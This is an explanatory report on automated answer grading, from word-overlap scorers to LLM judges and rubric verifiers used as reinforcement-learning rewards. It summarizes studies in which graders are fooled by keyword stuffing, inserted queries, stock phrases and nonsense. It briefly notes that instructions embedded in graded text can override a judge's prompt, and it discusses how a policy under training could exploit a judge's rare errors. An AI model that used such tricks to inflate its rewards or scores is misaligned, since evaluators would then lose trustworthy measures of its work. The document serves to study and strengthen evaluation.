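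A right-or-wrong mark also hides why an answer failed. *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) was a competition in which programs had to give each student's answer one of five labels, using the question and a reference answer. The answers came from an electricity tutoring program and from tests on many science topics.

| Label | Meaning | Share of electricity answers | Share of science answers |
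|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Complete paraphrase of the reference answer | 41% | 42% |
| Partially correct | Contains only some of the required information | 23% | 22% |
| Contradictory | Contradicts the reference answer | 28% | 9% |
| Irrelevant | On the subject, but without the required information | 3% | 27% |
| Non-domain | Not about the subject, such as "I don't know" | 5% | 0.4% |

The reversed balloon answer would be contradictory, and the bare list of keywords would probably be irrelevant. The organizers also ran easier versions of the task with fewer labels, and compared every program with a simple baseline that used word overlap. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the labels and five test sets. (The averages for three and five labels give more weight to common labels. With only two labels of similar size, this makes little difference.)

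| Labels to tell apart | Best program | Median program | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, incorrect | .720 | .676 | .682 |
| Correct, contradictory, otherwise incorrect | .614 | .566 | .535 |
| All five | .547 | .454 | .436 |

With two labels, more than half of the nine programs did no better than measuring word overlap. The best program's lead over word overlap was .04 with two labels, .08 when it had to pick out contradictions, and .11 with all five labels. Word overlap is a fair guide to whether a sincere answer is right, but a poorer guide to what is wrong with it. The other programs also had trouble identifying what was wrong.

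The programs also depended on having seen other students' answers to the same question. With five labels, the best program overall scored .625 on science questions from its training data but .356 on new science questions, below the .402 scored by word overlap. Perhaps the program had mostly learned which words appear in good answers to particular questions.

In a pilot task, Dzikovska and colleagues broke each reference answer into "facets", pairs of key terms with a relation between them. For example, one reference answer is that you can recognize a fruit by the seeds inside it, and one of its facets links "contains" and "seeds". For each facet, a program had to decide whether the student had expressed the relation. Only one team took part, and its best attempt reached F1 scores of .765 to .816. These scores are encouraging, but the organizers had removed every facet that a student contradicted.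 They had also removed facets about negation and cause, because those relations were hard to define. A text is most likely to have the right words but the wrong meaning in these cases.

In the anatomy exam that Bernard and colleagues studied, a word matcher could misgrade even an answer that consisted of a single fact. They graded 368 students' answers to 54 questions with decision trees that checked only for particular words. For a picture of the papillary muscles in the heart, the tree checks for "muscles", then "papillary", then words that would make the answer wrong, such as "atrial". On average, the trees agreed with expert markers on 94.49% of the answers.

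This works when the question asks for a name, but it worked less well when a question asked what the papillary muscles do. Pressure in the ventricles closes the valves between the heart's chambers, and the papillary muscles keep those valves from being pushed back the wrong way. The experts accepted "keep av valves closed" and rejected "contract av valves closed", which wrongly describes the muscles as closing the valves. The tree passed both, probably because it had learned to associate "closed" with correct answers. Trees also rejected correct answers that used unusual words, and their accuracy fell as students used a wider vocabulary (a correlation of −.71). Bernard and colleagues suggest writing questions with fewer ways to phrase the right answer, although they aren't sure that such questions help students learn.

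### Answers written to fool the graders

The students in these studies were trying to answer the question. *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer* (Ding, Riordan and colleagues, 2020) tested how automated graders score nonsense. The researchers generated 25,000 nonsense answers to the ten questions from the Hewlett Foundation's competition. Some were random letters or words, some were lists of nouns, and some were correct answers with the words shuffled. They gave these to two typical automated graders and counted an answer as rejected only if it scored zero.

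| | Agreement with markers on real answers (weighted kappa) | Nonsense rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Grader using counts of words and letter sequences | .673 | 77% |
| Neural network | .771 | 53% |

The neural network marked real answers more accurately but accepted nonsense more often, so anyone who chose a grader by its agreement with markers would have chosen the one that was easier to fool.

A grader that looks at short letter sequences helps honest students because it can recognize "bambboo" as a misspelling of "bamboo", but it can also give marks to random letters. On one chemistry question, one such grader had learned to reward "ns", "nv" and "kg", probably because "ns" and "nv" occur in useful words such as "constant" and "investigation", and because "kg" is a useful unit. It gave "nswvtnvakgxpm" full marks and accepted more than 90% of the random-letter answers to that question.

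When Ding and colleagues removed letter sequences and single words from this grader, it rejected nearly all examples of most kinds of nonsense but became less accurate on real answers. Adding shuffled answers, marked as wrong, to its training data worked better overall and did the least harm to its marking of real answers. The researchers also tried a spelling check that flags an answer if at least 86% of its words are not in a dictionary. It caught a lot of random text but also flagged 3.6% of the real answers, and it can't catch a list of correctly spelled nouns.

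A cheating student would be more likely to submit a plausible wrong answer than random letters, so *Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2022) inserted adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers. The answers were still wrong, but the added words lowered the accuracy of graders built on BERT and T5, two widely used language models, by 10 to 22 percentage points. Human graders found the altered answers less natural, but were not significantly more likely to suspect cheating.

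In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, all three simulated cheating strategies fooled a medical exam grader that had not trained on them, but training on examples of one strategy also helped against others. This is more promising than ETS's detector for BABEL essays, which dealt with a single generator. However, the researchers had simulated all the cheating and wanted to test attacks closer to what students really do.

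### Language models that write and match the nuggets

By 2024 a language model could replace the human matcher without counting words, and it could write the nuggets too. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoNuggetizer, a program that used a language model for both tasks to grade a TREC evaluation. The systems being graded had to write answers of up to 400 words from a collection of web passages. Jimmy Lin, one of the researchers, had helped build POURPRE nearly twenty years earlier.

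AutoNuggetizer gives relevant passages to GPT-4o, which lists at most 30 nuggets of up to 12 words each and labels them vital or okay. The program keeps the 20 most important. GPT-4o then decides whether an answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

NIST's assessors needed about two and a half hours per question to write nuggets by hand, but about an hour to edit a list that GPT-4o had drafted. To test the automatic scores, Pradeep and colleagues compared them with the assessors' scores for 45 sets of answers. On the 36 questions for which assessors had edited a draft list and done all the matching themselves, the two rankings of systems had a *τ* of .887. Ignoring ties, the rankings put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. On another 20 questions, for which assessors had written the nuggets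 from scratch, *τ* was .727.

When Lin and Demner-Fushman applied POURPRE to the 2003 systems' answers, it reached almost the same system-level agreement as AutoNuggetizer by counting words. The comparison is not quite fair to AutoNuggetizer, because POURPRE used nuggets written by people and graded much simpler answers. Still, a *τ* of almost .9 between rankings of systems doesn't show whether the matcher captures the answers' meaning, because averaging hides errors on individual answers, as it did for ROUGE.

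Agreement on individual answers was much lower. The table gives *τ* for the 36 questions with edited nuggets, first for ranking different systems' answers to the same question, then for ranking all answers to all questions together.

| What GPT-4o did | Answers to the same question | All answers together |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the nuggets and matched them | .490 | .328 |
| Only matched nuggets that people had edited | .662 | .599 |

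A *τ* of .490 means that, given two answers to the same question, GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on which was better only about three times in four. Pradeep and colleagues call the automatic scores inadequate for "fine-grained debugging of individual answers". This matters for training because a policy gets a reward for each answer it writes, not for its average rank among other systems.

Some of the disagreement came from the choice of nuggets, since using the edited ones raised both figures. The rest came from the matching. On the edited nuggets, the assessors found full support 35.6% of the time and GPT-4o 27.2%, partly because GPT-4o chose "partial support" nearly three times as often as they did. The main score gives no credit for partial support, so GPT-4o was a somewhat stricter marker. Pradeep and colleagues warn that another prompt or model might behave differently, and they didn't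 measure how often two human assessors would disagree.

AutoNuggetizer also checks only whether the expected facts are present, so an answer that contains every nugget can add false claims without losing points. Answers are no longer penalized for length, as they were in 2003, although the 400-word limit restricts padding. FActScore, a 2023 method that Pradeep and colleagues mention, divides a machine-written biography into small facts and calculates what share of them a source supports. This catches false additions, but a biography can still score well if it leaves out most of what the reader needs.

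*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), an earlier report on AutoNuggetizer, ends with the hope that researchers can now "climb hills quickly and in a meaningful way", that is, improve their systems by repeatedly raising the score. Whether a higher score reflects a better system depends on the list of facts as well as the matcher. If the list for the balloon question only requires an answer to mention the density of helium, even a perfect matcher should give the reversal credit for that fact. If the list requires the claim that helium is less dense than air, a word matcher will still give the reversal five-sixths of the credit.

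## Do language-model judges read for meaning?

AutoNuggetizer uses a language model to check whether an answer contains each fact on a list. Many other graders have no list and leave the whole judgment to the model. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that a developer prompts to score a text or to pick the better of two. It needs no keywords or weights fitted to old marks, because the prompt describes a good text in ordinary English.

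A typical prompt contains a question, a text and a scale. Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, asked models how well a passage answers a search query, on this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | The passage is all about the query and gives the exact answer |
| 2 | It gives some of the answer, but unclearly or buried in other material |
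| 1 | It seems related but does not answer the query |
| 0 | It has nothing to do with the query |

The simplest way to use a language-model judge is to prompt it for a number without an explanation. Other prompts have the judge explain its score first, include a reference answer, or call for several scores, as Zhao and Li's did for concept coverage and relation accuracy.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so the judge's score is a likely continuation of the prompt. The model's internal representation of each word depends on the words before it, so "dense" has one representation after "less" and another after "more". This gives the judge a way to tell the reference answer about the balloon from its reversal. The model has also learned from a vast amount of text that expresses the same ideas in different ways, so it can connect "weighs less than the air it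 displaces" with lower density. But the model can produce a score without checking the claim. Texts that repeat the words of a question are usually about that question, so a model may have learned to give a high score for the words alone.

A judge's average accuracy, its resistance to a fixed set of tricks and its resistance to training have to be tested separately. A judge that matches human scores on ordinary texts can still give unearned credit to a text with the right words added. A judge that withstands every trick on a researcher's list can still fail when a training process searches for new ones.

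### Accuracy on ordinary texts

Zhao and Li's results show that LLM judges credit more than vocabulary when students answer sincerely. Their science answers had the same five labels as those in SemEval-2013 Task 7. On a scale from 0 to 4, the three models gave correct answers an average of 3.08, partially correct ones 2.48, irrelevant ones 1.57, contradictory ones 1.27 and non-domain ones 0.72. A contradictory answer often repeats much of the reference answer, so scoring by word overlap would tend to place it above an irrelevant one, but the LLM judges scored it lower on average. A formula that combined answer length with several measures of word overlap reached an AUC of only .756, well below that of any of the three models.

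Averaging the three models' scores produced 156 errors, compared with 154 for GPT alone, and all three models misjudged the same 89 of the 996 answers. Zhao and Li didn't test a plain prompt that asks for a single score, so their results don't show whether splitting the score into parts helped.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) reports less favourable results. It combines 890 results from studies that used language models to mark answers to the ten questions from the Hewlett Foundation's competition. The models agreed less closely with human markers on the reading questions, where the marker has to interpret what a student means, than on the science questions. Agreement was also lower for GPT-style models, which use only the words before each word, than for models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides. Questions on which human markers agreed closely were not reliably easier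 for the models.

Hardy reports that, with prompting alone, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 did far worse than the baseline from 2012. The older programs had learned from many marked answers to the same questions, including any habits of the markers, while a prompted model has only its instructions and perhaps a few examples. Their better results therefore don't necessarily mean that they understood the answers better. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the models of late 2026, and Hardy advises readers to trust the direction of the effects but not their size. The published results may even overstate performance, because nearly all the other studies Hardy found on this dataset left out some of the ten questions or the usual measure of agreement.

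Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 more recent judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On pairs of chatbot answers that human experts had compared, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts' choice 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was .511. If there were two equally common verdicts, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about .70, so part of the gap probably comes from ties, which the raw percentage leaves out.

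The choice of judge mattered much more for recognizing correct answers than for matching the experts' preferences. The 21 kappas ranged from .376 to .511 on the preferences. They ranged from .271 for Mixtral 8x22B to .875 for Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct verdicts. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on preferences and next to last on JudgeBench, so a judge can agree with experts' preferences fairly well and still be poor at recognizing correct answers.

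### Search words in irrelevant passages

Alaofi and colleagues tested nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI on 4,222 passages that NIST's assessors had already judged. Most of the larger models agreed with the assessors about as well as people had agreed with each other in earlier studies, but the models tended to call too many passages relevant. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 called 53% of the passages relevant, meaning a score of 2 or 3, compared with 33% for the assessors. It was right 92% of the time when it called a passage irrelevant, but only 56% of the time when it called one relevant.

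GPT-4 wrongly called one passage relevant to the search query "business architect role definition". The passage begins "What does a business architect do? Business Architect Role Definition" and continues with more questions and headings, but it never answers the questions. On average, the passages that GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query's words, compared with 74% for those it rightly called relevant.

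To test whether the words themselves caused such errors, Alaofi and colleagues tried a version of keyword stuffing. They used passages of 100 random words and real passages that both the assessors and the model being tested had judged irrelevant. They inserted either the whole query or its scattered words into each passage. A careful reader would still have scored every passage 0.

With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave the top score to about 26% of the nonsense passages that contained the query. It made fewer such errors when the prompt asked for an explanation or for several scores, and when the query's words were scattered. The real passages wrongly raised its scores more often, but usually only to 1. Most of the other models were also susceptible to some degree, although GPT-4o did well, especially on the nonsense passages.

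The good agreement figures had hidden this because the passages tested were the top results of seven search systems. Even the ones that GPT-4 correctly rejected contained 69% of the query's words on average. None of them was nonsense with a query inserted, so the test could not show the effect of the words alone. Kappa also counts a mistake caused by stray query words the same as any other mistake. Across models and prompts, higher agreement correlated with smaller errors on the stuffed passages (−.68), but the simplest prompt did well on agreement and was still much more vulnerable than the others.

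A later experiment confirmed GPT-4o's resistance. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, added queries or keywords to unrelated passages and to scrambled words, up to three times each. GPT-4o gave the top score to at most 0.2% of the resulting texts in any condition. Llama-3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was nearly as resistant, except that it gave a 2 or a 3 to 22.3% of the texts in which the keywords followed scrambled words.

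Tamber and Lin also inserted an unrelated sentence into passages that did answer the query. GPT-4o still gave 53% of them the top score when the sentence came first and 31% when it came last. Adding a second unrelated sentence at the start raised the share slightly, to 56%. When GPT-4o had written the original answers itself, at about 200 words each, all of them got the top score even with the inserted sentence.

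Tamber and Lin also count a score of 2 as a successful attack, which brings the success rate for inserting a single opening sentence to 98%. This seems too strict, because the scale defines a 2 as an answer buried in other material, which describes these passages well. The top scores are harder to defend. GPT-4o gave credit for the answer and often made no deduction for the surrounding text, much as fact-by-fact marking makes no deduction for false additions. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o would detect a contradiction, because the inserted sentences did not contradict the answer.

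Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated words from meaning more cleanly. They took passages that both the assessors and the model had rejected, and put one new sentence at the start of each. For the query "do goldfish grow", they used these three:

| Inserted sentence | Contains the query's words | Answers the query |
|---|---|---|
| "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan…" | No | Yes |
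| A statement that "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping | Yes | No |
| "do goldfish grow" | Yes, as a whole | No |

Yu and colleagues tested four open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Most of the models gave passages with the paraphrased answer a 1 or a 2. The researchers consider this too low, but a 2 seems fair for one good sentence in front of an irrelevant passage. The scores for the other sentences were the bigger problem. Gemma-3-4B scored the list of words about as highly as the answer, and it gave most passages with the bare query a 3, which is more credit for the question than for its answer. Qwen-3-8B mostly gave the list of words a 0, and both Qwen-3-8B and Mistral-7B were fairly resistant to the bare query.

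The models' confidence did not help identify their errors. When they had to choose between relevant and irrelevant, all four assigned an average probability above 95% to both their correct and their incorrect verdicts.

*The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Duong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in somewhat larger open models. Adding the query raised the rate of false "relevant" labels from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. The strongest models of 2026 may well resist this trick as GPT-4o did, but a developer who needs millions of verdicts during training has good reason to choose a small, cheap judge. Unlike keyword counters, LLM judges can also follow instructions inside a graded text, which *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*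 (2026) reports can override those of an unprotected prompt.

### Altered student answers

The best evidence that a carefully built system can resist simple tricks comes from a test of personal and professional skills. Students read about a situation, such as two friends who disagree over how to run a group project, and write what they would do. The scoring system uses GPT-5-series models to detect relevant features in each answer, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict. A regression formula fitted to human ratings then turns these features into a score from 1 to 5.

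In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) altered 545 real answers in several ways and had the system score them again. They measured each effect with Cohen's *d*, roughly the change in the average score divided by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Change to the answers | Average score | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
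| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence naming the tested skill added | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Summary of the situation added | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock phrase added | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Repetition lowered the language-model judge's scores, although it had raised e-rater's. It had also raised a more recent neural scorer's scores by 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6, according to Walsh and Ivan. Summarizing the situation made the answers 77% longer but didn't change their scores, so the language-model judge didn't reward length for its own sake. Random spelling errors hardly affected its scores until about a third of the characters were wrong.

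The stock phrase was "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner". It is relevant to many of the situations, so it might deserve some credit. But adding it shrank the spread of the scores from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones. A student with nothing to say could memorize the phrase and use it in every answer.

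Off-topic answers received large penalties but still got some credit for being in the right area. An answer to the wrong question kept about a third of its points above the minimum when the two questions tested different skills, and about two thirds when they tested the same skill. Some of this credit may be fair, because advice on one group project can apply to another. Still, only 13% of the off-topic answers on the same skill got the lowest possible score.

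Walsh and Ivan also had a language model rewrite the answers in simpler or more complicated language. One rewrite, in short words and sentences suitable for a young child, scored 4.6, the same as the original. On average, though, the simplest versions scored 2.89 and the most complicated 3.22. The difference is small, and the simplest versions were also shorter, so they may have lost some content. Still, it is consistent with Page's old preference for long words.

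Both authors work for Acuity Insights, the company that administers the test, and they examined only their own system. They chose each alteration in advance and applied it to every answer, so the study did not test optimization pressure from a student or program searching for phrases that raise the score.

### Length, confidence and formatting

A preference for length is hard to measure because longer texts often contain more. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the average gap fell to about one word and the longer summary won 57%.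 Most of the advantage disappeared with the extra words, but those words may have carried useful information, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage was bias.

With length controlled, the judges had to choose one of two summaries, and swapping the summaries' positions reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The summary next to the article usually had the advantage. Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge relies on position when it can't detect a clear difference in quality.

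Norman and colleagues found that judges had almost no preference for longer answers. In their comparisons of chatbot answers, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below .011 for all 21 judges. Even a fair judge should show some correlation if longer answers tend to be more complete, so the method of measurement may account for part of the result.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) dealt with this problem by using some pairs in which one answer was padded with filler and others in which one answer was cut short. All five models it tested chose the complete answer over the shortened one in 88% to 100% of cases. Most of them also generally favored longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones. In Yu and colleagues' tests, shortening a passage without changing its meaning lowered the scores from all four small models, while lengthening it could raise low scores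 and reduce high ones. Length still influences many judges in 2026, but the size of the effect varies too much between models and tasks to sum up in a single figure.

Confident wording can also make a false answer look better. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs the plain, correct answer that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death with the false answer "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously". In another pair, the false claim that phones die if they charge past 100% comes with a citation to a 2021 paper. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), earlier research found that fake references and rich formatting sway both LLM and human judges. A 2024 test of six biases, including a tendency to side with the majority, found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons.

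References and confident wording are proxies much like Page's. Careful writers cite their sources, and people who know a subject often write about it confidently. But anybody can add a reference or the word "indisputable" to a false claim, with even less effort than it takes to pad an essay.

### From fixed tricks to training

A low failure rate is reassuring when each writer gets only one attempt. In the worst of Tamber and Lin's query and keyword tests, GPT-4o gave the top score 0.2% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds would be

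1 − 0.998^*N*

This is 18% for 100 attempts and 98% for 2,048, the most summaries that Stiennon and colleagues chose from in their tests of ROUGE.

The calculation is too pessimistic because it treats attempts as independent, when a judge that rejects one stuffed passage will probably reject similar ones. But training reinforces each success, so a policy can learn to exploit even a rare error by the judge regularly. Walsh and Ivan tried one stock phrase and gained 0.17 points on average. A policy trained against the same system could try thousands of phrases and learn which one works best for each kind of question.

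A fixed test also covers only the tricks its designers thought to include. They probably would not have anticipated the German hotel review that a translation model learned to write when it was trained to score well on BLEURT.

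## How does a rubric verifier decide what earns credit?

Most of these LLM judges gave each text a single score, which doesn't show what earned it. A rubric verifier works through a list of weighted criteria and decides whether the answer meets each one, much as TREC's assessors did with their nuggets. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used such a list to grade the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Against physicians' criteria for health questions, the summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. They earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, so their main fault was leaving things out.

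Reinforcement learning had worked best where a program could check the answer, for example by comparing a number with the solution to a mathematics problem or by running tests on code. A program can't check advice to a patient in this way, because many different answers are acceptable and most are better in some respects than in others. In 2025, developers began to train models on such tasks with rubrics. The usual alternative was a reward model trained on human preferences, but Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that these models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. They treat exact checking as the simplest rubric, with one criterion of weight 1. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that a right-or-wrong reward carries no information about the reasoning behind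 an answer, so rubrics can also help when an exact answer exists.

### HealthBench and its physicians

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own criteria. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote about 48,000 criteria, worth between −10 and 10 points each. One criterion adds 7 points if the answer "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections". Another subtracts 8 if it "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose". GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The answer's score is its total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive points.

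OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's verdicts against physicians' judgments on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. For each pair, two to five physicians had judged whether the answer met the criterion. OpenAI measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Random guessing scores about .5 or less, and OpenAI reported .709 for GPT-4.1. Agnoli and colleagues, *MeditronFO* (2026) and *JHealthBench-L* (2026) later ran similar checks.

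| Check | Grader against physicians | Physicians against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues: GPT-4.1, sample of 3,000 pairs | .707 | .681 |
| *MeditronFO*: Gemma-4-31B, all 29,511 pairs | .698 | .672 |
| *JHealthBench-L*: English-language graders, 52 cases | .667–.674 | .728 |

In the two larger checks, the grader agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other. The physicians often disagreed, so this test was fairly easy to pass, as it was for Page's program in the 1960s. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that their agreement ranged from .57 to .73 depending on the conversation's theme. It argues that GPT-4.1's .709 mostly reflects cases that physicians can't settle either. That is plausible, but it also means the test is a weak measure of how carefully the grader reads.

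The check also leaves out most of the criteria. Physicians labelled answers only against HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which are general and recur in many conversations. Of the 41,180 criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used, 85% were each specific to one conversation. A grader's performance on the general criteria may not carry over to these specific ones. *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific criteria, and that the difference between them varied with the type of criterion.

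### Rubrics from language models

Training a model takes tens of thousands of questions, and few developers can pay physicians to write rubrics for all of them. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Given a question and its reference answer, the model wrote an average of 7.5 criteria and labeled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common mistake). The researchers turned these labels into weights of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

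*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that starts from flawed answers instead. Small models wrote answers of varying quality to 130,000 real user requests. A larger model then listed the ways an answer to each request could fail, turned them into yes-or-no questions, and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100. For each question, a judge scores an answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers average 25 such scores. If a short program can settle the question exactly, they average in its result too.

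One user asked for a sentence with the word "dense". The first checklist item is "Does the generated text contain the word 'dense'?" and the second is whether the sentence is coherent and grammatical. Keyword-level credit is right for the first item because the user wanted the word itself. A program can also check for the word more reliably than a language model can. The researchers wanted easy-to-check items because earlier work had found that unearned rewards often do more harm in reinforcement learning than missed ones.

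### One request or many

A verifier can judge the criteria one at a time, as HealthBench's grader does, or all together. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, recommend a separate request for each criterion. They argue that a verifier judging all the criteria together may confuse different qualities, or that a good impression of one may raise the scores for the others, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) offers some support from essay scoring, where using a separate request for each quality halved the halo effect.

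That result concerns numerical scores. For yes-or-no criteria, it seems to matter less whether the judge receives the whole rubric in one request or each criterion separately. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, normally send the whole rubric at once. When they tried separate requests on medical answers, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three LLM judges both ways on 5,003 text-criterion pairs. Separate requests cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much and didn't change their main conclusions about how the judges compare with cheaper classifiers. A developer who sends the whole rubric at once therefore probably loses little accuracy on ordinary answers, but neither experiment shows which arrangement is harder for a policy to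 exploit.

### From verdicts to a reward

The last step combines the verdicts into one number. Mahmoud and colleagues use this formula:

reward = [Σ₊ *wᵢgᵢ* + Σ₋ |*wᵢ*|(1 − *gᵢ*)] / Σ |*wᵢ*|

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *gᵢ* is 1 if the verifier decides that the criterion describes the answer and 0 if not. Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights, and Σ₋ over those with negative weights. An answer therefore earns credit for each desirable feature it has and each undesirable feature it lacks, and the reward lies between 0 and 1.

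Suppose a policy answers the balloon question with "Buoyancy lifts the balloon because helium is more dense than air". The table shows the verdicts of two verifiers. One checks the answer's claims, while the other checks only its topics and so misses the error about density.

| Criterion | Weight | Checks claims | Credit | Checks topics | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says helium is less dense than air | 5 | No | 0 | Yes | 5 |
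| Names buoyancy | 3 | Yes | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Makes a false statement about density | −2 | Yes | 0 | No | 2 |
| Reward | | | 3/10 = 0.3 | | 10/10 = 1.0 |

The answer gets one word wrong, and two criteria worth seven of the ten points depend on that word. The second verifier misreads the answer and awards those points, so the policy receives full marks for a false explanation.

HealthBench's formula scores the same answer (3 − 2)/8 = 0.125 with the first verifier and 8/8 = 1 with the second. These scores differ from those in the table, but for any one rubric, the scores from both formulas rise linearly with the total points for met criteria, so both always rank answers to the same question in the same order. GRPO, the training algorithm that Gunjal's and Mahmoud's teams both used, depends mostly on that order. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm reinforces those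 that score above the group's average. *Autorubric* uses HealthBench's formula but raises any negative score to zero, so an answer that consists only of the false statement about density scores the same as a blank one.

Even a verifier that reads perfectly can reward hedging if the weights are wrong. Suppose a policy guesses whether helium is more or less dense than air and is right half the time. If it names buoyancy and makes one guess, it scores 1.0 when right and 0.3 when wrong, an average of 0.65. If it names buoyancy and makes both claims, it meets both positive criteria, loses only the two points for the false statement, and scores 0.8. Hedging no longer gives a higher average score once the penalty reaches 5, the weight of the true claim.

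### Gains from training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared rubric-based rewards with a simpler reward, where the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over the simpler reward of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

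Much of the improvement on HealthBench may have come from the reference answers rather than the rubrics. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on some of HealthBench's own conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
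| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without a reference answer scored only 0.3 points higher than an overall rating made with a reference answer.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini also graded the final HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% gain could reflect that model's biases. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence because its questions have fixed answers. In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better than a weighted sum of separate verdicts. The headline figures come from this method, so they show that a judge gives more useful rewards when it has a rubric to read, but they are weaker evidence for the formula above.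 The method also doesn't produce the itemized verdicts that make rubrics easy to interpret.

The checklist researchers trained a version of the same model to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers. Of the rewards they tested, only the checklist reward improved the model on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, its score rose from 78.1 to 84.1. The paper's title is a little too strong, since training with one reward model led to a much higher score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness (44.8 against 36.2 with checklists). In early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, which can mention every item in a checklist without delivering any of them. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without unnecessary material.

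### How wording sets the level of credit

The wording of a criterion limits what even a perfect verifier can do. Apart from the first, which comes from the checklist paper, these examples are from Mahmoud and colleagues' classification of rubric items:

| Criterion | What earns the credit |
|---|---|
| "Does the generated text contain the word 'dense'?" | A word |
| "The response discusses treatment options for X" | A topic |
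| "Lists at least three symptoms of X" | Enough items of the right kind |
| "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy" | A particular claim |
| "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions" | The truth of the whole answer |

An answer that recommends the wrong treatments still discusses treatment options, so a perfect verifier should pass it. The criterion about plasma specifies which quantity increases more, so an answer that reverses the two should fail. The last criterion is the most demanding because it doesn't specify which statements are incorrect, so the verifier has to know enough medicine to recognize them.

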